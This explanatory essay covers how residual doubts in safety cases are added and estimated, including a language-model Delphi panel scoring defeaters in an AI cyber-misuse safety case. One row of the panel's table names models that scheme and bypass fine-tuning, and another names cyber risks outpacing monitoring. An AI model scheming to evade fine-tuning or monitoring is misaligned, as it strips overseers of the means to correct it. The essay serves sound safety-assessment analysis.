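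An error rate of 1% implies that about one of the reviewer's hundred warnings is a real fault. Without a record of the engineers' errors, a cautious assessor might assume that they misjudged every warning. Each warning would then carry a risk of 1 in 2,000 per year, which is five times the threshold and significant on its own. These doubts are therefore minor only because of the evidence about the engineers. If that evidence is weak, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using a better analyser or checking the code by a different method.

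Many doubts have no such record, so developers have to ask experts. In the Delphi method, an established way of doing this, each expert gives an estimate, sees a summary of the group's answers, and revises the estimate over several rounds. The exchange can correct simple misunderstandings and bring out information that only one person had. It can also lead experts to agree when they are all wrong for the same reason.

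### A panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues tried the Delphi method with language models in place of the experts. They used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and assigned them 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies gave probabilities for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points. For the final figure, the researchers took a weighted average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed little between rounds.

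Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all with answers that became known after the model's training data ended. They found the panel better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, even though the humans could use more recent information. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance actually happen. However, a forecaster can be well calibrated without being good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and the panel's answers were less extreme than the humans'. A hundred questions are also too few to show whether anyone can recognise a risk of 1 in 100,000.

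The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in a safety case about cyber misuse was right. The table gives the average and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Defeater | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 points |
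| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 points |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% | 6 points |
| Evaluators under pressure bias the tasks | 66% | 4 points |
| Developers cannot see all enhancements to a model | 62% | 7 points |
| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% | 5 points |

Barrett and colleagues regard the small spread as a sign that the method is consistent. It shows that another team using the same model and instructions would probably get similar figures, which is an advantage over asking a few people whose answers may vary widely. But the figures could still be wrong, because all 50 copies were trained on the same data and an error they share will appear in every run. The procedure also encourages agreement, because each copy receives the others' answers and the ones that hold steady count for more.

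The spread is also too large to rank most of the defeaters reliably from one run. Seven of the eight averages lie between 62% and 73%, and neighbouring ones differ by at most 4 points. Only the average for the defeater about scheming is clearly different from the rest.

The panel may be least reliable on questions that depend on people's decisions, such as whether a company will shut down a profitable model. Many of its largest differences from Metaculus forecasts were on questions about politics or organisations, where events had moved on since the model was trained. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining the models with human experts, who could add recent information and judge the models' reasons.

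The panel's figure for each defeater is the chance that the objection is right. Even if that figure is accurate, someone still has to estimate the chance of serious harm if the objection is right. To keep the risk below a threshold of 1 in 10,000 per year, that chance would have to be below about 1 in 1,900 per year for the defeater about scheming, and below about 1 in 7,300 for the defeater at 73%. These limits differ by a factor of four, while guesses about the harm could easily differ by a factor of a thousand. The percentages are more useful for helping to decide which defeaters to investigate first, as Barrett and colleagues intend. They expect developers to remove or reduce most of these defeaters, many of which may be significant as they stand.

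### Attacks that nobody has foreseen

Some doubts may be impossible to estimate with any of these methods. One is the doubt about monitoring in the cyber-misuse safety case, because nobody can convincingly estimate the risk of an attack that nobody has foreseen. Barrett and colleagues expect the same problem with other kinds of harm from advanced AI.

They suggest emphasising resilience more and arguing that it will be sufficient, but they do not develop the idea. A developer might, for example, try to show that the organisations at risk could restore their systems quickly after any attack. Experts would then have to estimate the most damage that could occur before recovery, but would not need to predict the attack itself.

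This approach is promising because people can sometimes limit a harm without knowing what will cause it. Hospitals with backup generators, for example, are safer in every kind of power cut. But the limit needs evidence. One step in the same safety case relies on the claim that no new type of attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage within seven days of its detection. The conclusion is that an AI-enabled attack will not do so either. Past attacks are weak evidence for this, since an AI-enabled attack might spread faster or hit more targets at once. Unless the developers can support a limit on the damage in some other way, they still have no estimate, and the doubt stays open.

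## Adding the doubts together

Once every doubt has an estimate, the assessors can add the estimates and compare the total with the threshold. The justification is Bloomfield and Rushby's sum of doubts rule, under which doubt in a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts in everything it depends on. They use the rule to work out confidence in the higher claims of a safety case from confidence in the claims below them, but the same reasoning works for risks.

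### Why the sum is an upper limit

In this rule a doubt is a number, the probability that a claim is false.

Suppose a conclusion C follows deductively from two claims, A and B. C must be true if A and B both are, so it can be false only if at least one of them is false:

P(C false) ≤ P(A false or B false)

Adding the two separate doubts counts the cases in which both claims are false twice, so they have to come off once:

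P(A false or B false) = P(A false) + P(B false) − P(both false)

The last term cannot be negative. Leaving it out can only raise the result, which gives the sum of doubts:

P(C false) ≤ P(A false) + P(B false)

The same steps work for any number of claims, including side-claims. If the doubts add up to more than 100%, the total counts as 100%, and the rule shows only that confidence is at least zero. This happens with the eight cyber-misuse defeaters if each would be enough to defeat the case, because the language-model panel's averages for them add up to 495%.

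The derivation doesn't depend on how A and B are related. Suppose the doubt in each is 0.1. The chance that at least one is false is 0.1 if they are always false together, 0.19 if they are independent, and 0.2 if they are never false together. The sum of the doubts is therefore exact only when A and B are never false together. Barrett and colleagues write that the sum is exact when the doubts are independent, and they list independence among the assumptions behind the rule. Both statements are wrong, and the mistake could lead an assessor to reject the rule when two doubts share a cause. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) identify the rule as a Fréchet bound, a standard result in probability that also holds for correlated claims.

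### Multiplying confidence instead

Bloomfield and Rushby also offer a less cautious calculation, the product rule. The probability that A and B are both true is the probability of A times the probability of B given that A is true:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If the claims are independent, learning that A is true does not change the probability of B, and the assessor can multiply the two confidences. Two claims at 0.9 then give a combined confidence of 0.81, while adding the two doubts and subtracting the total from 1 gives 0.80.

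Bloomfield and Rushby argue that multiplying the probabilities of claims can be right even when the claims aren't independent. They say people assess each claim as part of a sound case, in which all the other claims are true, so the figure they give for B is "really" the probability of B given A. This depends on what the assessors assumed when they chose the figure, and their assumptions may differ.

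Bloomfield and Rushby's example of dependence is a computer that must keep its tasks from interfering with each other. One claim covers interference in timing and another in memory, but the same operating system kernel may enforce both separations. If a faulty kernel is the only reason to doubt either claim, and the doubt is 0.1, the claims are either both true or both false, and the correct confidence in both is 0.9. The product rule gives 0.81, which is too low. Bloomfield and Rushby expected reasonable estimates to lie between the results of the two rules, but here the correct figure is above both.

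Dependence can also make the product too high. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget and team may serve both cyberattack monitoring and the procedure for taking a model offline. If the budget can pay for good monitoring or a fast shutdown but not both, one of the two claims is likely to be false, and multiplying the separate confidences does not account for this. Adding the doubts avoids this problem. Researchers are still looking for a more precise method. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes a way to carry belief, disbelief and uncertainty through a whole argument, but leaves the systematic treatment of dependent evidence to future work.

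The two rules give similar results when the doubts are small. If *n* claims each carry a doubt *d*, the product is (1 − *d*)ⁿ, which expands to 1 − *nd* plus much smaller terms, while the sum of doubts gives exactly 1 − *nd*. The table shows some results Bloomfield and Rushby calculated for a step with one side-claim, assuming equal confidence in the side-claim and every subclaim.

| Subclaims | Confidence in each claim | Product rule | Sum of doubts |
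|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

### One limit for three kinds of doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby use similar reasoning to set an upper limit on the doubt from their three sources. They consider, one at a time, the ways a claim could be false.

The argument may not be deductive. The total includes the full probability of this, as if the claim were always false when the argument has a gap. This is pessimistic, because a claim can be true even if the argument for it is faulty.

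The parts of a deductive argument might not fit together properly. Software can check this, so Bloomfield and Rushby assume that the developers have already rejected any argument that fails the check, and they set the probability of this flaw to zero.

What remains is an argument that is deductive and fits together. Its conclusion can be false only if one of its starting points is, which means that either a piece of evidence fails to support its claim or a reasoning step does not apply in its context. Adding the chances of these gives the full limit:

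P(claim false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

"Interior" is their word for doubts about reasoning steps inside the tree. Their derivation uses joint probabilities in some places where it should use conditional ones, but the result is correct. They suggest that adding the doubts might be an easier way to reach it, and it is, because the claim can be false only if at least one of the three kinds of doubt is justified. The probability that the claim is false is therefore at most the sum of the three doubts.

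Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1% chance the list of hazards is incomplete, a 2% chance some evidence is misleading, and a 0.5% chance a theory does not apply. The doubt in the claim is then at most 3.5%. This limit holds only if the assessors have found every residual doubt. They still have to turn the result into a risk.

### Adding up the hundred warnings

For the static analyser's warnings, the assessor already has a risk for each doubt, 5 in a million per year. The chance that at least one warning leads to a serious accident is at most the sum:

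| Warnings | Total risk per year | Compared with 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 in 100,000 | half the threshold |
| 19 | 9.5 in 100,000 | just below |
| 20 | 1 in 10,000 | equal, so not below |
| 100 | 5 in 10,000 | five times the threshold |

The reviewer can therefore accept at most 19.

Using the product rule instead of adding makes almost no difference. If the hundred warnings are independent, the chance that none leads to an accident is 0.999995 to the power of 100, which leaves a risk of 4.9988 in 10,000, compared with 5 in 10,000 from adding. For 20 warnings, the product rule gives a risk 0.005% below the threshold, so strictly it would allow one more warning than adding would. Nobody can estimate the risk of a misread warning accurately enough for that to matter. An assessor may as well add the risks, which is easier and does not require the warnings to be independent.

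### How fast confidence falls

The totals look much worse when people apply the same rules to confidence in a whole safety case, because doubts about claims are usually much larger than 5 in a million.

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on a small part of the cyber-misuse case, the claim that the developer will detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Their calculation has seven inputs: confidence in the evidence for detection, for updating the safety case and for shutdown, confidence in a side-claim for each of these, and confidence in a side-claim for the step that combines them. They chose illustrative figures of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the evidence. The product rule then gave a confidence of about 0.2. The doubts added up to more than 1, so the sum-of-doubts rule gave a confidence of zero.

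Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence. The seven doubts may total no more than 5%, or about 0.7% each, so every input needs about 99.3% confidence. The product rule gives the same answer to one decimal place. They expect this level to be extremely difficult to reach for any of these claims, and the complete safety case has many more claims than this fragment. They add that even 95% may not be enough where the possible harm is very serious.

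Bloomfield and Rushby report a similar calculation for a larger tree. Each step has three subclaims and a side-claim, and confidence in everything at the bottom is 0.99. By the product rule, confidence falls to 0.96 one level up, then to 0.85, 0.52 and 0.07 at the fourth level, where the sum of doubts gives zero confidence. The result depends only on the items at the bottom, and a tree of this shape has 256 of them. For 95% confidence at the top, each item would need about 99.98% confidence.

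### Whether a more thorough case scores worse

These calculations seem to penalise careful work. Each new claim adds some doubt, so adding a claim lowers the score and deleting a whole branch of the argument raises it. Barrett and colleagues make this objection, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the effect and call it counterintuitive.

They reply that the developer cannot simply delete the branch. Unless the branch was redundant, removing it means the step above is no longer deductive. The doubt moves from an assessed claim to a gap in the argument. The case would then fail the logical assessment, and nobody would calculate confidence in it until the developers had closed the gap.

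Bloomfield and Rushby also reply that extra steps can justify more confidence in each step. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires developers of the more critical software to write both high-level and low-level requirements, and to check the code against the low-level ones. For less critical software, they may check the code directly against the high-level requirements. Suppose an assessor has a confidence of 0.90 in that large step, but 0.98 in each of the two smaller ones. The longer argument then gives a confidence of 0.96, which is higher than the 0.90 from the shorter one. Bloomfield and Rushby also let assessors raise or lower a calculated figure to reflect how well the developers have justified a step.

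The reply about deleted branches is convincing, but it relies on people to notice the gap, because the gap doesn't show up in the arithmetic. The adjustments are a weaker answer. Barrett and colleagues call them ad hoc and subjective, and the adjustments also make it harder to compare one team's figure with another's. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little meaning to the absolute figures and recommend them mainly for comparing arguments or finding weak areas.

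A list of residual risks has the same problem. For the same machine, a reviewer who stops after finding ten warnings will report a total of half the threshold, and one who finds all hundred will report five times the threshold. A low total is therefore reassuring only if there is reason to think the search was thorough.

### When doubts should not simply add

By the end of 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either rule for general use in calculating confidence. They had concluded that claims support a conclusion in different ways and that each way needs its own calculation.

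Sometimes two claims support the same conclusion by different means. Suppose assessors are 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, meaning code that can never run, and 90% confident from static analysis. Adding the doubts gives 85% confidence, less than from testing alone, because it treats both claims as necessary. But the problem survives only if both methods miss it, so if they fail independently, the doubts can be multiplied. 5% of 10% is 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. If the assessors are only 90% confident that the methods are independent and sufficient, that adds another 10% doubt, and overall confidence falls to about 89.5%.

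In other arguments, each claim covers a separate part of the risk. In one of their examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another, and 10% from everything else, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%. Simply adding the doubts gives 35%. But each doubt matters only for its own part of the risk, so Bloomfield and Rushby weight them:

10% × 0.6 + 5% × 0.3 + 20% × 0.1 = 9.5%

They keep the old rules for some arguments in which every claim has to hold, and they discuss Barrett and colleagues' detection and shutdown example as one such argument.

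The total for the hundred warnings still holds after the change. The weighted calculation is still a sum, and a risk per year already contains the weight, because it includes how often the doubt would matter. Each warning is a separate way for an accident to happen, and none is evidence that another is harmless. In the 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby still want assessors of residual doubts to ask whether there are tens of minor warnings or hundreds.

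### Graydon and Holloway's tests

The sum of doubts and the product rule are two of many proposed ways to quantify confidence. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve others for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Six used theories that separate disbelief from lack of knowledge, and one used weighted averages.

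Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each proposal's example, to check that they understood the method. They then changed the example and looked for a result that no sensible engineer would accept. They found one for nine of the twelve methods. Two of the others had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example unsuitable for the test. Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all the methods had given implausible results, which overstates the finding.

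In many of the altered examples, the method hid missing evidence or evidence against safety. An average can do this. If developers have complete evidence that they have dealt with nine hazards and none for the tenth, a plain average gives 90% confidence. Adding the doubts would give zero confidence, because the doubt about the tenth hazard is 1. Other results depended on how broadly the engineers had happened to define a hazard.

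Graydon and Holloway also found very little evidence that the methods worked. Ten of the twelve had no empirical test. Researchers had compared the results of another with the judgements of 31 master's students, but had used the same data to set the method up and to test it. For the last method, 13 of 21 safety experts surveyed agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments, which is evidence about their opinions rather than about accuracy.

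Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods went wrong because they used a single number to express both how strong the argument was and whether it was an argument at all. In Assurance 2.0, people first judge whether the case is sound and calculate confidence only if it is. The case whose developers had no evidence about the tenth hazard would be judged unsound, so nobody would calculate a percentage for it.

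This is a good answer to examples with missing evidence, but it does not establish that the percentage for a sound case is accurate. In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby reported that their new method is not susceptible to the counterexamples. Graydon and Holloway had set a higher standard, asking for controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone relies on such numbers to approve a critical system.

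### Shared causes and combinations of faults

An assessor can add correctly and still get a misleading total. The most familiar worry is shared causes, although they affect the sum less than one might expect. Suppose one engineer read all hundred warnings, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that he or she misunderstood the programming language and got them all wrong. In that case the machine would have a hundred real faults, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of causing a serious accident, and the chance of at least one such accident would be about 4.9% per year. Multiplying this by the 1 in 100 chance of the misunderstanding gives 4.9 in 10,000, slightly less than the sum of 5 in 10,000.

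The total is almost the same, but the risk is much more concentrated. The machine is probably free of these faults, but if it has them, it is very dangerous. A company that runs a hundred such machines should expect either no accidents from this cause or about five every year. An assessor who sees only the total cannot tell this apart from a steady, low risk.

Combinations of faults are a more serious problem. The sum of doubts covers an accident only if at least one of the doubts could account for it on its own. Suppose one warning is that a machine's brake may act half a second late, and another is that its sensor may detect people half a second late. The machine still stops in time with either fault alone, so an assessor who considers them separately gives each a risk of zero. The sum is then also zero, even though the machine would hit someone if it had both faults.

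Here a shared cause greatly increases the risk. If the engineer's mistakes are independent, the chance that both warnings are real faults is 1 in 100 times 1 in 100, or 1 in 10,000. If one misunderstanding would cause both mistakes, the chance is 1 in 100. Suppose the two faults together would cause a serious accident with a probability of 1 in 100 per year. The pair then carries a yearly risk of 1 in a million if the mistakes are independent, and 1 in 10,000, the entire threshold, if they share a cause. A hundred warnings form 4,950 pairs, too many to examine closely, so engineers would have to look for the pairs that affect the same safety function.

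*Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021), a report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes how nuclear analysts usually account for combinations of failures. Analysts define an accident scenario as a starting event, such as a fire, followed by particular failures of equipment or people. They work out how each failure changes the chance of the next before adding up the frequencies of the scenarios. The assessor of the machine could similarly list "late brake and late sensor" as a separate item with its own risk.

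### Safeguards that several hazards share

A safeguard can also fail because too many hazards depend on it at once. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement's *Interpreting ALARP* discusses the British legal duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". They found safety cases in many industries that claimed this duty was met for the whole system because it was met for each hazard, usually without explaining why that followed. One reason it may not follow is that an operator's attention may be the safeguard against several hazards. If these arise together, the operator may have too little attention for any of them.

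Suppose each of two hazards arises on 1 day in 100, and the operator fails to deal with a single hazard 1 time in 10,000. Each hazard then carries a risk of 1 in a million per day, and the sum is 2 in a million. By chance alone, both will arise on about 1 day in 10,000. If the operator fails 1 time in 10 when dealing with both, those days add a risk of 10 in a million, five times the original sum. Power cuts that set off both hazards would make such days more common.

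Menon, Bloomfield and Clement also warn that a measure against one risk may increase another. Their example is a submarine, where protection against fire may make drowning more likely. Developers who reduce the risk from one doubt therefore have to check whether the repair has changed any of their other estimates before they subtract the improvement from the total.

### Cautious and realistic estimates in one sum

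Engineers seldom estimate every figure on a list of doubts with equal care. They may study some doubts closely and give others a deliberately high figure to save time. The IAEA report warns that this mixture can mislead readers about where the risk comes from.

For example, suppose nine doubts each have a realistic estimate of 5 in a million per year, and a tenth has a cautious estimate of 80 in a million although its real risk is also 5 in a million. The estimated total is 125 in a million, which is above the threshold, but the real total is 50 in a million. The tenth doubt seems to cause most of the risk, but if the developers respond by redesigning the part it concerns, they will reduce the real total by at most 5 in a million.

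The cautious figure can also make a harmful change look small. If a change to the machine doubled the other nine risks, the estimated total would rise by 36%, from 125 to 170 in a million, while the real total would rise by 90%, from 50 to 95. An estimate that is too high is therefore safe for checking a total against a threshold, but not for comparing two designs or deciding what to repair first.

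Estimates can also be unintentionally too low, because people often give the value they think most likely. Suppose experts believe that a doubt's risk is probably 1 in a million per year, but see a 10% chance that it is 100 in a million. The average, weighted by probability, is 10.9 in a million. For ten such doubts, the most likely values add up to 10 in a million, but the averages add up to 109 in a million, which is above the threshold. The averages are the right figures to use because, as the IAEA report explains, average frequencies add correctly whatever the shape of the uncertainty, even when the uncertainties depend on one another.

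Some figures should not go into the sum. Nuclear analysts calculate the chance that a particular event, if it happens, will damage a reactor's core, and the report cautions that adding such figures for different events may be meaningless. To get a risk per year from fires and floods, analysts first have to multiply the chance of damage given a fire by how often fires occur, and do the same for floods. The IAEA report accepts sums that combine an average with a rough, cautious figure, as long as analysts understand and document what the sum means.

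## How a list of small risks can hide its total

Engineers usually record residual doubts in a register, which lists each doubt with a verdict. A manager can find every verdict acceptable and approve a system whose total risk is far too high. The likelihood of this mistake depends partly on how people divided the doubts into entries and groups.

### Splitting one doubt into many

The developers of the machine could have recorded the hundred warnings as a single doubt, that "the engineers may have misread the analyser's warnings". That doubt would carry the whole risk of 5 in 10,000 per year, so it would be significant. Recording each warning separately produces a hundred minor doubts instead, although the machine is equally dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby define significant and minor for an individual doubt, but their definitions do not specify what counts as one doubt.

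Long before Assurance 2.0, the safety engineer P. L. Clemens criticised methods that list hazards line by line, each with its own severity and probability (*Risk Assessment*, 2000). Analysts who use these methods compare each risk with a limit, although the risk of the whole system is roughly the sum of the individual risks. Codes and standards encourage this habit because they typically prescribe a remedy for each hazard, such as guardrails on a high platform or hearing protection near loud machinery, so a system can comply with every rule and still be too dangerous.

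Clemens also warned that an analyst could use splitting for "artful deceit". Suppose a vehicle may lose a front wheel at highway speed, which would make it impossible to steer and cause a fatal crash. If this risk is too high, the analyst can instead assess the individual studs that hold the wheel on. When one stud's thread fails, the others take the load, as designed, and nobody dies. The analyst can then list each stud failure as harmless, and the extra detail makes the analysis look more thorough.

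This is worse than splitting up the warnings. Adding up the hundred warnings still gives 5 in 10,000, because each entry includes its share of the serious accidents. The list of studs no longer contains the fatal crash, so the total of its entries leaves the crash out too. An assessor has to ask what happens if several studs fail together, for instance because a mechanic forgot to tighten them.

Both kinds of splitting leave signs, such as many entries with nearly the same wording and the same estimate, or an entry whose worst result is much milder than the accident the part is there to prevent. *Risk assessment process*, a textbook chapter on workplace safety, calls the extreme form "salami slicing" and warns against components so small that the assessment makes no sense.

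Detail is still useful, since engineers can often estimate a small part more accurately than a large one. Clemens advises choosing a level of analysis that suits the system, and describing the method well enough for an independent reviewer to judge how thorough the analysis was. He does not give a procedure for adding the risks. He observes that people rarely multiply severity by probability because the numerical data are often unavailable.

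His advice on repairs does follow from the sum. A reduction of a given size lowers the total by the same amount whichever entry it comes from. Suppose the same money could pay for either a repair that halves a doubt adding 60 in a million per year, or a tool that settles ten warnings adding 5 in a million each. The repair would lower the total by 30 in a million and the tool by 50, but someone who looked only for the worst entry would choose the repair.

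### What a risk matrix loses

When analysts lack numbers, they often use a risk matrix, a table of likelihood categories against severity categories with a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. Analysts can't add these ratings together. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes an international standard that gives one of the method's limitations as the lack of any particular number of low risks that is equivalent to a medium one. A register with a hundred low entries therefore has no overall rating to show when the total risk is too high.

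In the best-known criticism of risk matrices, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox calculated that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, and sometimes a higher rating to the smaller one. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on the matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

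One of Cox's examples shows how a risk matrix can underrate small harms that recur. Krisper (2021) retells it in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, using a matrix from a US military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent, but an ounce is a negligible spill and ten pounds is at least a marginal one, so the small leak gets a medium rating and the large leak a high one. Over a week, however, the small leak spills 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the large one.

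Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's concern on real data about twelve infections transmitted by donated blood. They used Canadian figures for how common each infection was and assigned severity scores from 10 to 100,000. The common infections were indeed mostly the milder ones. The matrix still separated low from medium risks correctly, and the researchers had to generate extra data points to produce a wrong ranking. They concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice, and that people should use matrices to inform decisions but not as the only basis for them.

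The risks rated low ranged from 0.003 to 3 on the paper's scale, a factor of 1,000. One of them, TT virus, accounts for more than four-fifths of the combined risk of the ten infections in that category. Counting the low entries in a register therefore gives little information about their total risk. If "low" covers everything from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 per year, thirty low entries could add up to anything from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000 per year. The lowest total is far below the reviewer's threshold, and the highest is three times that threshold.

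A matrix may not be the clearest way to present even individual risks. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which matrices were not always better than plain text. Labels that reflected how steeply the scales rise improved understanding.

Organisations can replace the ratings with numbers and add those. Barker, Groom and Hogan (2025), in *A Risk Aggregation Approach to Support Risk Assessment*, do this for ships. They stress that a tolerable rating for one risk does not guarantee a tolerable overall risk, and that showing many risks on one coloured chart does not combine them. They convert each severity category into a range of deaths, counting injuries as fractions of a death. They then multiply the frequency of each accident by the number of deaths raised to the power 1.4, and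 add the results.

The formula uses a power because society dreads large accidents more than small ones. An accident with ten deaths counts as about 25 deaths. But the same power makes fractions smaller, so an injury worth a tenth of a death counts as only about a twenty-fifth of a death. Ten such injuries together count as 0.4 of a death instead of one. A formula that adds risks can therefore still understate many small ones. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that the total depends heavily on the weights, and they consider how to convert injuries to deaths a policy decision that individual assessors should not make.

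### Groups that each pass

Sorting entries into groups solves part of the problem, because it makes people add up similar doubts. But a list of groups can hide its total just as a list of single entries can. Suppose a safety case has five groups of minor doubts, concerning the static analyser, the sensors, the tests, the maintenance schedule and the operators' instructions. Each group has a total risk of 5 in 100,000 per year, half the threshold, and someone makes sure that it stays there. Each group is manageable on its own, but together they carry a risk of 2.5 in 10,000 per year, two and a half times the threshold.

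Bloomfield and Rushby's published definitions do not prevent this, because they apply to one group at a time. At final assessment, the definitions allow doubts to remain if their risks are negligible, or minor but manageable. The five groups meet that condition, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not state a further test for all the groups together. A reader could create such a test by treating all the minor risks in the case as one set, but the wording does not require that reading.

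An overall test would fit their reasoning, because their upper limit on the doubt in a claim already combines every kind of doubt, and small groups of risks can add up just as small individual risks do.

Without an overall test, developers can hide an excess by regrouping the risks. The hundred warnings fail as one group. But if the developers sort them by software module and find ten in each of ten modules, each group totals 5 in 100,000 and could pass as manageable. Six groups would be enough, since a group can pass with up to 19 warnings.

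| How the register records the same doubt | Risk per year that people compare with 1 in 10,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One entry | 5 in 10,000 | significant |
| A hundred entries in one group | 5 in 10,000 for the group | minor, but the group may not stay |
| A hundred entries in ten groups | 5 in 100,000 for each group | minor and manageable |

The total can stay hidden without anyone being dishonest, because different teams look after different modules, and each may keep its own list and report that its risks are under control. A register that has a verdict for every group but no figure for all of them combined is a warning sign, especially if several groups are close to the limit.

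British regulators and defence officials have recognised that a list of small risks can hide their total. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells its inspectors that companies should consider the "full picture" and not look at hazards in isolation, in a slice of time, or location by location. HSE still wants companies to examine single locations afterwards, because a safety measure that is too expensive to install everywhere may be worth its cost at the most dangerous places. Dividing the risk into small units therefore helps companies decide what to repair, but it is a poor basis for accepting the total risk.

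DE&S's *System Safety Risk Management* (2019), guidance from the organisation that buys and supports equipment for the British armed forces, includes tests of individual risks and tests of total risk. For some low-risk systems, and for others early in their development, a project may set a target such as "no Class B or higher risks", where the letter is a risk's rating from a matrix. A system with two hundred Class C risks would meet that target. For many military systems, DE&S expects numerical assessment, and its numerical targets can cover the total risk to a person or group.

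### Accepting each item and accepting them all

Philosophers have studied a similar problem about belief since the 1960s. Henry Kyburg presented the lottery paradox in *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* (1961). Imagine a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. The paradox arises from three premises that look reasonable:

1. It is rational to accept a statement that is probable enough.
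2. If it is rational to accept each of two statements, it is rational to accept both together.
3. It is never rational to accept a contradiction.

Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If that is probable enough, it is rational to accept that ticket 1 will lose, ticket 2 will lose, and so on. Combining these statements one by one, we can conclude that every ticket will lose. But it is also rational to accept that one ticket will win, so the premises lead to a contradiction and at least one must be wrong. Raising the required probability does not help, because a larger lottery produces the same contradiction.

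David Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965) uses a book as its example instead of a lottery. A careful author has good reasons for every statement in the book, yet writes in the preface that the book surely contains some mistakes. It seems rational for the author to believe each statement and also to believe that they are not all true.

The reviewer of the machine is in the same position as the author. If the engineers have a 99% chance of being right about each warning, the reviewer can reasonably accept that any particular warning is a false alarm. But if the engineers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all hundred warnings are false alarms is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one is a real fault.

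Kyburg himself replied by rejecting the premise about combining statements. Accepting each of many statements would then not commit anyone to accepting them all together. But ordinary reasoning depends on combining statements, since anyone who relies on an argument with several premises has to accept those premises together.

Other philosophers reject the premise about probability. Dana Nelkin argued in *The Lottery Paradox, Knowledge, and Rationality* (2000) that statistics alone do not make it rational to believe that a ticket will lose, because nothing connects the belief with the fact that would make it true. This is plausible for lottery tickets but less helpful for the preface paradox, because the author has ordinary evidence for every statement. Richard Jeffrey proposed dropping acceptance and using only degrees of belief. That removes the paradox, but an assessor eventually has to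 approve or refuse the system.

Bloomfield and Rushby cannot simply adopt Kyburg's reply, because their logical assessment combines claims at every step. They rely on a strict standard for accepting each claim. But they let residual doubts stay because the risks are small, and this brings back the problem the standard was meant to prevent.

Accepting a risk is easier to understand than accepting a statement. A lift that holds ten people can carry any one of a group of twenty, but not all of them at once. There is no paradox, because allowing each person to use the lift doesn't allow them all to use it together. Similarly, the reviewer can expect one of the warnings to be a real fault and still approve the machine, provided the total risk is below the threshold. An author publishes a book despite expecting a few mistakes because their combined harm is tolerable.

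### How people judge risks that accumulate

Experiments suggest that people often underestimate how quickly small risks accumulate. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978). A car trip in the United States then carried about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of death and a 1 in 100,000 chance of disabling injury. Over 50 years and about 40,000 trips, the chances rose to 1 in 100 for death and 1 in 3 for at least one disabling injury.

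The researchers gave some students the risks for a single trip and others the risks for a lifetime of driving. About 10% of the single-trip group said they would use seat belts more, compared with 39% of the lifetime group. Both sets of figures describe the same danger, so the difference came from whether the researchers presented it per trip or over a lifetime. The experiment measured what students said they would do, which may differ from what they did.

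Maya Bar-Hillel used bets to study how people judge combined probabilities in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973). Participants could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10% were red, replacing the marble each time. Most preferred the single draw, although it wins 50% of the time and the seven tries win 52%. Compared with the single draw, they also tended to prefer a bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles, which wins only 48% of the time.

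People seem to start from the probability of one draw and adjust it too little. An assessor who did the same with a register would underestimate the chance that at least one doubt matters and overestimate the chance that every safeguard works. But the differences between Bar-Hillel's bets were small, so her results do not show how large the mistake would be for a hundred doubts.

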